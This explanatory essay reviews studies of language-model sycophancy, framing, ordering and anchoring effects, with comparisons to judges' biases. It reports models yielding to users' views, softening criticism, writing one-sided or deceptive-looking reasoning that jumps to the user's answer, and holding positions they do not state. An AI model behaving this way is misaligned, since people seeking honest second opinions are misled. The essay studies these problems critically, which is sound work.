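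The human rate on the forum posts was 0% because the researchers had selected posts whose writers the readers had condemned. Any disagreement with the readers therefore counted against the model, so a model with its own, more lenient standards would score badly even if it never changed its verdict to please anyone. The models also approved of 47% of the harmful acts on which they took a position, but there was no human rate to compare this with.

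### The same post, judged as someone else's

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares each model with itself rather than with a human standard. The researchers gave seven models 200 posts from the same forum in two versions. In the detached version, the model had to comment on the actions of "the narrator". The researchers worded this request five ways and took the majority verdict. In the addressed version, the model received only the post, as a message from the user. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each reply implied that the post's author had acted wrongly.

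Every model became more lenient when it addressed the post's author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical verdicts, GPT-5 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 46.3%. The models rarely changed a favourable verdict to a critical one. Claude did so for 0% of its favourable verdicts, GPT-5 for 3.5% and Llama for 4.0%, but Claude and Llama had judged only 12 and 25 posts favourably.

The share of critical verdicts that disappear is a yielding rate, as defined here. If the detached verdicts were 85% accurate, as in the worked example, approval would have a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 from Claude and 1.7 from Llama, compared with 5.67 for a detached verdict. Criticism that remains in the addressed version would be as strong evidence as detached criticism.

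On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models rarely moved from disagreement to full agreement. Llama moved from disagreement to partial agreement in 46.8% of cases, and GPT-5 often stopped taking a position. The models also withheld a verdict more often when the researchers told them how the user had been feeling. On the first forum, loneliness increased the share of withheld verdicts by 12.9 percentage points on average and distress by 10.3, but joy also increased it by 7.8. Claude's responses changed little when it received the information as background, and more when the user mentioned the distress in conversation.

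The comparison is flawed because only the detached version asked the model to evaluate, and a reply that merely sympathised was counted as finding no fault. Models may therefore have criticised less in the other version partly because nobody asked them to. *ELEPHANT*'s test of both sides did ask for a verdict, and many models still sided with the narrator, which suggests that the instruction is only part of the explanation. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote forum posts in the third person, the gap between GPT-4o's rate of validation and the human rate fell from 76 percentage points to 32, but the model's acceptance of the author's framing rose slightly.

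### Why training favours agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is the training on human preferences described earlier. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that the leading assistants of the day were sycophantic across several kinds of open-ended task. They traced this partly to people's judgments of which answer is better.

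Cheng and colleagues looked for a preference for agreement in public collections of paired replies, where one reply in each pair was marked as preferred. Among pairs of replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In a random sample of 10,000 pairs from a collection designed to make assistants helpful and harmless, 47% of preferred replies and 41% of rejected ones avoided direct guidance. Training could turn a slight preference into a strong tendency because it applies the preference repeatedly. But the preferred replies were no more likely to accept the user's framing, so these comparisons don't explain why models accept it more often than people do.

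The same researchers also tested the reverse by training Llama 3 8B on pairs in which the preferred reply validated the user only where human advisers had. Before this training, the model validated users 59 percentage points more often than people did, and afterwards 12 points less often. This is better evidence than the collections provide, because it shows that preferences can change the behaviour substantially. An equivalent attempt to stop the model accepting doubtful assumptions had almost no effect.

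Developers who want to correct the tendency face a commercial difficulty, because participants in the *Science* experiments rated the agreeing replies as better.

### What reasoning changes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Feng and colleagues found that this usually makes them less likely to yield to the user's view. On questions with a correct answer, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B gave up 38% of its correct answers for the user's suggestion when it answered directly, and 8% when it reasoned first. The rate fell from 5% to 1% for o3-mini but rose from 8% to 17% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

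When reasoning didn't stop a model from yielding to the user's view, it often made the yielding harder to spot. When three open models yielded on questions with a correct answer, their reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then jumped to the user's. Less often, it contained a miscalculation or an invented fact that led to the user's answer. On questions without a correct answer, the models mostly wrote one-sided arguments that left out the drawbacks of the user's choice. The length, vocabulary and tone of the reasoning hardly changed.

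Feng and colleagues call such reasoning deceptive, which goes further than their evidence. The reasoning before a wrong answer to a mathematics problem usually contains a mistake, whether or not a user suggested the answer. The abrupt jumps are stronger evidence of deception. For someone checking a decision, though, the one-sided arguments are probably the bigger problem, because a reader who already favours the conclusion has no particular reason to notice what is missing.

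A user can also supply the faulty reasoning. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave models probability problems together with a user's wrong answer. The set of counterintuitive problems had only 20 items, and the models averaged 59% on it without any suggestion. In relative terms, accuracy fell by 11% when the user gave only a wrong answer, by 7% when the user added an argument invented by the researchers, and by 34% when the argument came from another model that had got the problem wrong. Every model was affected, and reasoning before answering did not clearly reduce the effect.

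With so few problems, the difference between 7% and 11% means little, but the 34% is hard to dismiss. Deference alone doesn't explain it, since a plausible argument can mislead even an adviser who isn't trying to please. The result matters most to people who reach a decision with one model's help and paste its reasoning into another for a check. The second model may already share some of the first one's errors, and the pasted reasoning adds a persuasive case for them.

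### When moving towards the user is reasonable

A model that reasons well will sometimes change its answer in response to the user. Suppose a model is 55% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and the user, who is right 70% of the time on such questions, disagrees. If their errors are independent, the user's answer now has a 66% chance of being right, and the model should switch. If the model had started out 95% sure, the user's answer would have only an 11% chance of being right, and the model should keep its own. Counting every switch as sycophancy would treat a justified switch in the first case the same as an unjustified one in the second.

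*BASIL* separates them with Bayes' rule, while Guo and colleagues sort the cases by how sure the model was beforehand. They put each question to a model 100 times (50 for GPT-5.4, the newest of their seven models) and computed the entropy of its answers,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. If all the answers are the same, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two options, *H* is 1. The researchers then offered the model a further option, always a wrong one, and asked it to choose between that and its first answer. They call a switch at *H* = 0 "pure sycophancy" and attribute the additional switching at higher entropy to uncertainty.

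Models switched answers more often when they had been uncertain. On economics questions, they switched 10.1% of the time on average when they had been certain and 37.6% when they had not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 5.5% to 21.9% on economics, but only from 16.6% to 18.1% on medical diagnosis. Models also switched more often when the new option was plausible. The rate usually rose too when the researchers attributed the option to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. Switching more often in these cases is sensible for an adviser, up to a point.

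The paper's title is stronger than these results justify. Removing the uncertain cases reduces the average switching rate from 31.3% to 29.0% on diagnosis and from 12.6% to 10.1% on economics, so most of the switching remains. This remaining switching may not be sycophancy. In the main test, the prompt offered the new option without saying that the user believed it, so some models may have taken the request to reconsider as a hint that they were wrong. A model can also be consistently wrong, so *H* = 0 doesn't mean that it had good reason to keep its answer.

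Every new option in the test was wrong, so it cannot show whether models yield more to users who are right. If they do, yielding would be less harmful to someone checking a decision. Guo and colleagues suggest that a tool for physicians should yield more readily than one for patients, because physicians know more. That makes sense for a tool that helps to reach a diagnosis. But a physician who has already made a diagnosis and wants it checked needs the view the model held before yielding, or the physician's own opinion counts twice.

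This defence of yielding is also weaker for the forum posts. The detached and addressed versions contained the same text, so the author supplied no additional evidence in the second. Kindness might justify gentler wording, but it doesn't make the author's conduct better.

### Models with opinions of their own

Newer models do not simply echo the user. In *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The questions had no accepted right answer and covered public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position. Then, in new conversations, they asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question with a user who leaned one way, or advise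 a user who faced the decision personally.

Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the tested model had chosen. Each question had two scores, one for the reply to a user who leaned towards the model's side and one for the reply to a user who leaned away from it. The average of the two scores measures how strongly the model favours its own side, and half the difference between them (the half-difference) measures how far it shifts towards the user's. A model that perfectly echoed the user would score +4 and −4, for an average of 0 and a half-difference of 4. Scores of +3 and +1 give an average of 2 and a half-difference of 1, which means the model mostly argues for its own side but shifts a little towards the user's.

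When asked to argue a side, all six models did so at nearly full strength, regardless of which side they had chosen themselves. They differed in discussion and advice. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open models, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B, mostly followed the user's lean. Grok 4.6 pushed its own position, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. Every model pressed its own view more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on policy. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the differences to training because all the models could argue either side. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not examine how the developers had trained the models.

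When a user discussed a question and leaned against the model's position, the reply criticised the user's side one-sidedly 46% of the time, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way as the model. One-sided criticism is therefore some evidence of what the model would have chosen without the user. In 85% of the critical replies, however, the model did not present any view as its own. Claude Sonnet 5 presented a view as its own in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%.

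The researchers also found traces of an unstated position inside the three open models, where "position" means only the side a model picks when it has to pick one. Ministral followed users' political leanings almost perfectly, yet a probe of its internal activity identified the side it had picked for itself with 88% accuracy, compared with 53% for the baseline. Pushing Qwen's internal activity away from its own side reversed its average advice, from +1.29 to −1.76. Other models did all the scoring, and their scores were not checked against human ratings.

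A model that argues for the same side whatever the user thinks is, in a narrow sense, independent of the user. Its agreement would therefore be stronger evidence that the user is right when the question has a right answer, but on a contested question it shows only which side that model favors.

A noncommittal reply is also hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer gave almost the same noncommittal replies on policy, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Claude on 4%. A user who got a balanced answer from each could not tell that one of them had a strong preference it hadn't stated.

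## How wording and one-sided accounts steer the answer

A user can reveal a decision without stating it. Padilla never told ChatGPT that he had ruled for the mother, but a yes to any of his four questions favoured her. The grammar of the request, the viewpoint and certainty of the account, and the choice of facts can each convey a decision to the model.

Suppose a manager has decided to dismiss an employee and wants to know whether she is right. She could put the case to a model in any of these four ways, all without mentioning that she has decided.

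| Version | What the manager types |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An employee with three years of good reviews has missed four of his ten deadlines since he moved to a new team in March. Should his manager dismiss him? |
| Different grammar | An employee with three years of good reviews has missed four of his ten deadlines since he moved to a new team in March. His manager should dismiss him. |
| Different viewpoint and certainty | My employee, who had three years of good reviews, has missed four of his ten deadlines since he moved to my team in March, and I'm sure he won't improve. Should I dismiss him? |
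| Different facts | An employee has missed four deadlines since March. Should his manager dismiss him? |

Changing the grammar adds no information about the employee, so it shouldn't change an independent adviser's verdict. The manager's certainty is a harder case because she knows him and the model has only her account. An adviser could reasonably treat "I'm sure he won't improve" as some evidence.

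Leaving out facts causes a different problem. The shortest version is true, and even a model with no tendency to please anyone might answer yes, because the facts it has support that answer. Suppose that, given accounts like this one, the model approves 95% of justified dismissals and 80% of unjustified ones. Its approval would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.19 and raise the manager's probability of being right from 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.93 for the blind model in the earlier example. The manager may leave out the good reviews without meaning to hide them, because they may seem irrelevant once she has decided.

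### Asking and telling

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that varied grammar, viewpoint and certainty together. The researchers began with 40 yes-or-no questions that reasonable people could answer either way, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. The questions covered hobbies, social relationships, mental health and medicine. GPT-5 turned each question into ten assertions, five affirming the claim and five denying it. In each set of five, one was a plain statement and the other four expressed a belief or a conviction, in the first person ("I believe") or the third ("the user believes").

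Including the original questions, there were 440 prompts. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times, in 150 to 200 words. GPT-5 and Sonnet then scored every reply from 0 to 15, adding up marks for excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, siding with the user's preferences and seeking validation.

Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. The researchers' estimates imply that turning a question into a plain statement multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 16. Adding "I believe" or "the user believes" multiplied them by a further 2.4, but changing a belief into a conviction multiplied them by only 1.1. Using the first person rather than the third raised the odds by about a quarter. Sycophancy therefore rose with certainty, as the paper emphasises, but most of that rise came from expressing a belief at all. In the manager's case,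 changing "Should his manager dismiss him?" to "His manager should dismiss him" would increase the odds most.

It is less clear how much of this gap is sycophancy. Most of the marks concern agreement with the user, and a question contains no claim to agree with. A model that favoured dismissal both times might score near zero when it answered the question and higher when it endorsed the statement, without changing its verdict. Each claim appeared in an affirmed and a denied form, so the researchers could have counted how often a model endorsed both. Their main comparison averages the two forms instead, so the study doesn't show how often models yield to the user.

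The size of the gap is also uncertain, so it is safer to rely on the order of the effects than on their size. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary puts the gap at 24 percentage points on the scoring scale. That would be 3.6 points out of 15, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's median score of 1, since ten of the eleven prompts were assertions. Sonnet also gave considerably higher scores than GPT-5, and this difference between scorers was larger than the effect of how certain the user sounded.

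### Turning statements into questions

Dubois and colleagues then tried turning assertions into questions before a model answered them. In one version, a separate model rewrote the assertion and gave the answering model only the question. In another, the answering model wrote the question itself before answering it, with the original assertion still in its context. They compared both with a plain instruction to respond "without being sycophantic" and with a control with no intervention.

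Having a separate model rewrite the prompt cut the odds of a higher score by about 81%. Having the answering model rewrite it cut them by 62%, and the plain instruction cut them by 46%. Changing "I" to "the user" helped least. On first-person prompts, it cut the odds by about a fifth, while the plain instruction cut them by about half. The separate rewriter probably did best because the answering model never saw the assertion.

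The institute advises users to ask whether something is true instead of stating that they believe it. This is easy to follow and probably good advice, though the scores may exaggerate its benefit for the same reason as before. It also changes only how the request is worded. Rewording "His manager should dismiss him" would bring back the neutral question, but it wouldn't restore three years of good reviews that the manager had left out.

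### Questions that lean

The wording of a question can still reveal what the asker has decided. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal choices, from naming a cat to taking a job offer, and allowed no other replies. He asked about both options of every choice so that a model's own preference for one would cancel out.

The wording of a supposedly neutral question strongly affected how often the models said yes. Questions like "Is Luna the better choice?" got a yes 48% of the time. The rate fell to 31% when the question also named the alternative, Willow, and rose to 71% when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" At 71%, the models must have approved both options in at least 42% of pairs. Approving both is defensible, since both are good names for a cat, but someone who asks only about Luna can't tell whether Willow would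 also have got a yes.

Parikh also tried "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" This raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. The prompt states the decision outright, so this is a case of yielding to a stated view. But it shows that ending on a question doesn't prevent this if the sentence before it reveals the decision.

Ending with "right?" made many newer models agree less often. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed slightly more often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked the neutral question, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. The same models usually agreed more when the user had "settled on" the option, which suggests that they weren't simply wary of people who fish for agreement. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on it". Parikh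 concludes that these models seem to react to the wording and not to the user's wish for agreement.

His results complicate the finding about certainty. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" got a yes 27 points more often than the same sentence with "right?". This may be partly because "maybe" turns the sentence into a question about whether Luna might be better, and it is easy to say yes to that about either name. The evidence on viewpoint is more consistent. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an earlier study in which first-person wording also produced more sycophancy than third-person wording.

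### When the client's story becomes the premise

The effect of a user's choice of facts is harder to study, because researchers need to know what the user left out or got wrong. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used court opinions to establish this. Twenty-five legal experts went through 461 disputes under Chinese and US law and recorded each fact both as the client believed it and as the court found it. About 69% of the facts were in dispute.

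A program playing the client, given only the client's account of the case, consulted a model acting as the lawyer. The model could talk with the client for up to ten turns before writing a memo. A panel of other models, which had the court's account, marked the memo. Human lawyers reviewed a sample of the panel's marks and agreed with 95.5% of them.

Fact coverage measures how many of the facts the model collected, whether or not it understood them correctly. Fact resolution measures how many it also handled correctly in its memo, for instance by treating a disputed belief as unproven. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for coverage and 0.58 for resolution. Its overall score for legal reasoning, which also counts whether it addressed the right legal issues, was 0.562, the best of 26 models.

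In one dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 asked the client many relevant questions and scored 0.95 for coverage, but only 0.10 for resolution and 0 for the legal issues. It had adopted the client's theory that the employer owed unpaid wages without first testing whether a contract or policy promised the bonus, or whether the figure on the pay slip was a commitment to pay. The memo still got a perfect score for being supported by the conversation, so a client who checked it against what they had told the model would have found nothing wrong.

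Models may also fill gaps in the story in the client's favor. In a dispute about an online report, the client gave short, evasive answers. Kimi K2.6 wrote a memo that treated the report as fabricated and its photo as identifiable, though the conversation had established neither. Similarly, if the manager doesn't mention that the employee moved to a new team, a model might assume the employee had been doing the same job all along.

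Zhang and colleagues take high coverage with low resolution as a sign of sycophancy, but it could also reflect poor legal reasoning. A model that didn't know which facts decide a bonus claim would get similar scores without favouring anyone. Across the 26 models, the scores for gathering information and for legal reasoning correlated at 0.94, so general ability probably explains much of the ranking. The benchmark also has no version in which the opposing party consults the model, so it can't show whether the employer would have received an equally favourable memo. *ELEPHANT* did make that comparison, using rewritten forum stories, and many models cleared both sides. The cause matters less to the client than the result, a memo that supports their theory without testing it.

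### A judge asks about "landscaping"

Legal interpretation is a simpler test of wording, because the question can be a single sentence and the facts stay the same. In *Snell* (2024), an insurance case before the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, the parties disputed whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom wrote in a separate opinion that dictionaries hadn't settled the matter for him. After seeing photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't explain why.

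One of Newsom's clerks asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The definition covered paths, fences and water features as well as plants, and practical aims as well as aesthetic ones. This matched Newsom's own impression, but he didn't want to accept it "just because it aligned with my priors", so he had the clerk also ask, "Is installing an in-ground trampoline 'landscaping'?" ChatGPT answered that it could be. Google's Bard was more equivocal.

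Newsom was right to be wary, and the second answer went against his reaction to the photographs. But in that question he asked about only one category. Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work did not include building recreational or playground equipment, and the court decided the appeal on that statement. If Newsom had asked whether a trampoline was recreational equipment, the answer might well have been yes too, just as Parikh often got approval for both options when he asked his models about each separately.

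Newsom acknowledged that lawyers and judges might shop among models or adjust their queries until they got the answer they wanted. He thought the risk was no greater than with dictionaries, especially if judges published their queries and the answers, as he did. Publication lets readers see how a question is slanted, but they still have to guess how the model would have answered a different one. Pruss and Allen argue that consulting models about ordinary meaning draws attention to the judge's discretionary choices without removing them.

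### Thirty answers to one question

Newsom returned to the subject a few months later in *Deleon*, a robbery case before the Eleventh Circuit (2024). Earlier rulings required the court to hold that a robber can "physically restrain" a victim with a gun, without touching them. Newsom followed those rulings but thought they were wrong. He asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained", and it described physical force or devices such as handcuffs, which again matched what he had assumed.

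When he put the question to Claude twice, he was troubled to get slightly different answers, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each, in a new conversation every time. The answers varied in length and examples but shared the core idea that restraint requires tangible force, through either bodily contact or a device. According to AEI, a think tank, he compared the small variations to the differences found in a survey of the public.

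Because all thirty answers responded to the same question, they show how much the answers vary by chance, which was very little, but not whether the wording steers them. A request for the general meaning of "physically restrained" naturally brings up handcuffs and straps. "Can a robber physically restrain someone by holding them at gunpoint?" might well have got a yes all thirty times. Newsom noted that other researchers had asked models to apply such phrases to the facts of a case, and wrote that he would be happy with a better question if there was one.

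Suppose a model answers yes to a neutral question 40% of the time and to a leading version of it 90% of the time. Someone who asks the leading version ten times will get about nine yeses and think the model is almost certain. Asking it a hundred times would give them a more precise estimate of the 90%, but they would learn about the 40% only by changing the wording. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, ran each of their prompts 100 times because they considered a distribution of replies more useful than a single best one. They were right, but each distribution shows only how the model responds to that particular prompt.

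The comparison with a survey is also weak because ten answers from one model are little more than one opinion. Daniel Ho of Stanford objects in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that models are not "a lookup engine for American English", because developers train and tune them to produce the kind of output Newsom received. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) finds that models' legal interpretations are unstable and differ from human judgements.

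### Changing the context

Carissa Chen, an economics and law student, ran a much larger test. Harvard Law School reports that she put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. The answer to the same question could change within a few months or when she added irrelevant context. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer on whether a tomato is a vegetable.

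This kind of instability differs from steering because the remark about red doesn't favour either answer. The remark makes a model's verdict less accurate without pulling it towards what the user already thinks, so a user who has decided could get a mistaken objection as easily as mistaken approval. Repeating the prompt with the same irrelevant remark wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem.

Chen suggests that when several models agree across different prompts and conditions, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, their agreement may indicate a genuine ordinary meaning. At the Harvard panel where Chen presented her work, Newsom said judges should not ask a model the question that will decide the case. Joel Erickson, who helped design Chen's experiment, expected the more general questions that Newsom prefers to be just as unstable, though nobody had yet tested them the same way.

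### The last thing the model reads

The order of the facts can steer an answer even when the account is complete. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one incriminating and one exonerating passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, with the passages in either order, and each model gave 720 final ratings. In some trials, the model also gave an interim rating after the first passage. The researchers compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

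| | Average rating, incriminating evidence first | Average rating, incriminating evidence last | Difference | Difference with an interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

The models and the human participants gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, so it may be fading as models improve. Chance doesn't explain the effect, since the average ratings for each case and order hardly changed when Bessis and colleagues adjusted a setting to make the models' replies more predictable.

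Better instructions didn't remove the effect of order either. The researchers told the models to act as legal experts, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their rating. For GPT-4o, the only instruction that clearly reduced the effect was to reason carefully, which lowered it by about 0.3 points out of roughly 1.5.

Someone who has made a decision may well end their account with the reason that settled it, where it would have the most influence. Even a manager trying to be neutral has to mention either the good reviews or the missed deadlines first. The interim ratings also resemble a common way of using a chatbot, in which the user tells half the story, asks what the model thinks, and then adds the rest. With GPT-4o, giving an interim rating raised the final rating of guilt in both orders.

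### A hearing with one advocate

A skilled advocate controls wording, order and emphasis at once. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* describes an experiment by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, two academics in Ireland, who used evidence from real cases in England and Wales, Ireland and the United States. One model argued for the prosecution, another argued for the defence, and a third decided the case. The researchers varied the advocates' strength to see how much it changed the outcome.

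Across 20 systems, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average, and 90% in the most extreme contests. If advocacy had no effect and each side had the stronger advocate equally often, the figure would be 50%. A judge ought to be open to persuasion, as Suttle told Legal Futures, or there would be no point in hearing arguments. It is hard to say how much influence is too much without running the same contests before human judges. The judging model in this experiment had no user to please, so removing sycophancy would not by itself make a model hard to sway.

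In these contests, even the weaker side had an advocate. But when the manager asks a model about dismissing her employee, the model receives only her account, and the employee's side is missing unless she thinks to include it.

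## Anchoring in judges and in language models

People who ask for a second opinion after deciding often mention a number, such as a prison sentence, a price or a grade. Asking "Does nine months seem right?" reveals the decision and supplies an anchor. An anchor can shift an answer even when the respondent has no wish to please the asker. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

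### Sentences set by dice

Judges are a hard test of anchoring, because they train to set irrelevant information aside and the law limits the sentences they can pass. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack reported four studies of legal professionals. In the first, a journalist asked some participants whether the sentence in a rape case would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. Those asked about three years gave longer sentences.

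The next two studies used the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that the number was random and reflected no legal expertise. The participants said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who had seen the nine-month demand chose longer sentences.

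Some of them may not have believed that the number was random, so in the third study junior lawyers threw dice to set the prosecutor's demand and wrote the result on their own questionnaires. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a demand of three or nine months. Afterwards, 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their sentence. Yet those who threw the low number gave an average sentence of about five months, and those who threw the high number gave about eight.

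Accounts of the experiment sometimes call the dice throwers judges, but they were less experienced than judges. Experience doesn't seem to reduce the bias, however. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that experienced judges in the group's studies were as biased as junior lawyers and felt much more certain of their sentences.

### Why an irrelevant number works

The researchers propose that an anchor changes which arguments come to mind. To say whether nine months is too high, a lawyer considers whether nine months could be right, and so thinks of reasons for a heavy sentence, such as the eleven earlier thefts. Those reasons are still on her mind when she chooses her own sentence. If the demand had been three months, she would have started by thinking of reasons for leniency. In the fourth study, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low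 one, which supports this explanation.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a different explanation, that people start at the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Englich objects that this works only for implausible anchors, since a person who finds a number acceptable has no reason to move away from it. The effect also depends on whether the comparison and the later judgement concern the same dimension, which counts against the explanation that the number simply lingers in memory. People may also take a number as a hint from whoever supplied it, which surely happens in court but can't explain the effect of the dice.

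If the researchers are right, an adviser who has seen the user's figure may offer sincere and relevant reasons for it. The user will take those reasons as support, and neither will notice that a different figure would have brought different reasons to mind.

### Anchors in more ordinary cases

Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, gave hypothetical cases to more than 600 trial judges in three countries. The judges passed shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. They awarded more compensation when they knew that the law capped it. Their sentences also depended on the order in which they saw the cases, and a plaintiff's mention of an award on a television court show affected their awards. Rachlinski and his co-authors argue that judges construct a figure for each case from whatever information is available,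 rather than measuring the case against a correct figure they already have in mind.

Sometimes the anchoring number has nothing to do with the judgement. In *How to hack a judge’s brain with science*, McKinney describes an experiment in which judges from Ohio, Texas and Canada fined a nightclub for noise. On identical facts, they gave much higher fines on average when the club was called "Club 11,866" than when it was called "Club 58". But judges can resist some biases. In another experiment McKinney describes, American judges decided whether a railway had to carry out repairs, and news of a recent accident made no difference to their rulings.

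Most of the sentencing experiments made participants say whether the anchor was too high or too low, which no court requires. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring* that the effect can disappear without this step. This seriously limits what the experiments can show about courtrooms, but it matters less for consultations, because someone with a sentence in mind might ask just that kind of question, such as "Is nine months too high?"

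Imhoff and Nickolaus gave 475 German law students the file of a manslaughter case, with sentencing demands from the prosecution and the defence. The prosecution and defence demanded 105 and 75 months in one version, 153 and 75 in another, and 153 and 27 in a third, which has the same average as the first. Half the students read the prosecution's demand first, and half read the defence's first. Both demands influenced the students' sentences, and the order made no difference. The results fit best with some students following the prosecution's number and others the defence's.

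This result counts against Englich's suggestion that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first. It also suggests that a second figure can offset the first, although the students may have been reasoning sensibly, since a lawyer's demand is some evidence of what sentence is usual. The dice experiment is valuable because real demands always mix information with anchoring, while a dice roll gives no information about the sentence.

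Anchoring is about as well established as any effect in social psychology. As Imhoff and Nickolaus note, Klein and colleagues repeated the standard estimation questions in 2014, when many famous results were failing to replicate, and found effects two to three times as large as the original ones. Those questions were about general quantities rather than criminal sentences, so the replication supports anchoring in general but not the three-month difference in the dice experiment.

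### A judge's own earlier ruling

In all these experiments, the anchor came from someone else or from chance. A person who consults a model after deciding has also committed to a conclusion, which may affect how they read the evidence even if nobody mentions a number.

In *‘Guilty, no doubt’*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019) studied this commitment in 64 Swedish judges. The judges read eight scenarios. In some, they decided whether to detain the defendant before trial, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and gave a verdict. Judges who had ordered the detention themselves rated both the incriminating evidence and the evidence as a whole as stronger than judges who had learned of a colleague's order. They were also more likely to convict, almost three times as likely according to McKinney.

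Some of that gap may have nothing to do with commitment. A judge who finds the evidence strong is more likely both to order detention and to convict, whereas some of the judges who learned of a colleague's order would presumably have released the defendant. The factor of three is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how much deciding affects a judge.

*From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (2019), a companion study by Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, followed the same Swedish prosecutors through a case. The prosecutors assessed suspects in a reasonably balanced way before and while deciding whether to charge them, but looked more for confirmation of guilt after pressing charges. Students given the same task leaned towards guilt throughout when the suspect was under arrest, so professional experience seems to have helped only until the decision was made.

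Lidén and her co-authors also tested a more orderly way of assessing evidence in a second experiment with the detention scenarios. In it, 80 law students either rated each piece of evidence separately before rating the whole or rated only the whole. Rating the pieces first made the evidence as a whole seem weaker but did not change the verdicts. The researchers conclude that changing the decision-maker is the more promising remedy.

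That supports getting a second opinion, but only if someone new makes the decision. Padilla still made it himself. If he read ChatGPT's answers the way the Swedish judges read evidence after ordering detention, he would have found its agreement more convincing than he should have.

### When a language model sees an earlier score

Companies now use language models to grade the output of other models, and the grader's input often includes the grade from an earlier round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether the earlier grade affects the new one in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the mark for acceptance. The texts were summaries, code reviews, stories and factual answers of fair quality. Sometimes the researchers gave the model only the task, the text and the marking guide. Other times they added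 a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a previous score. They picked that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text.

| Model | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
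| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave reliably lower scores when they saw the note, though the drop was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models were not consistently less affected, and two of the most capable models changed their scores the most.

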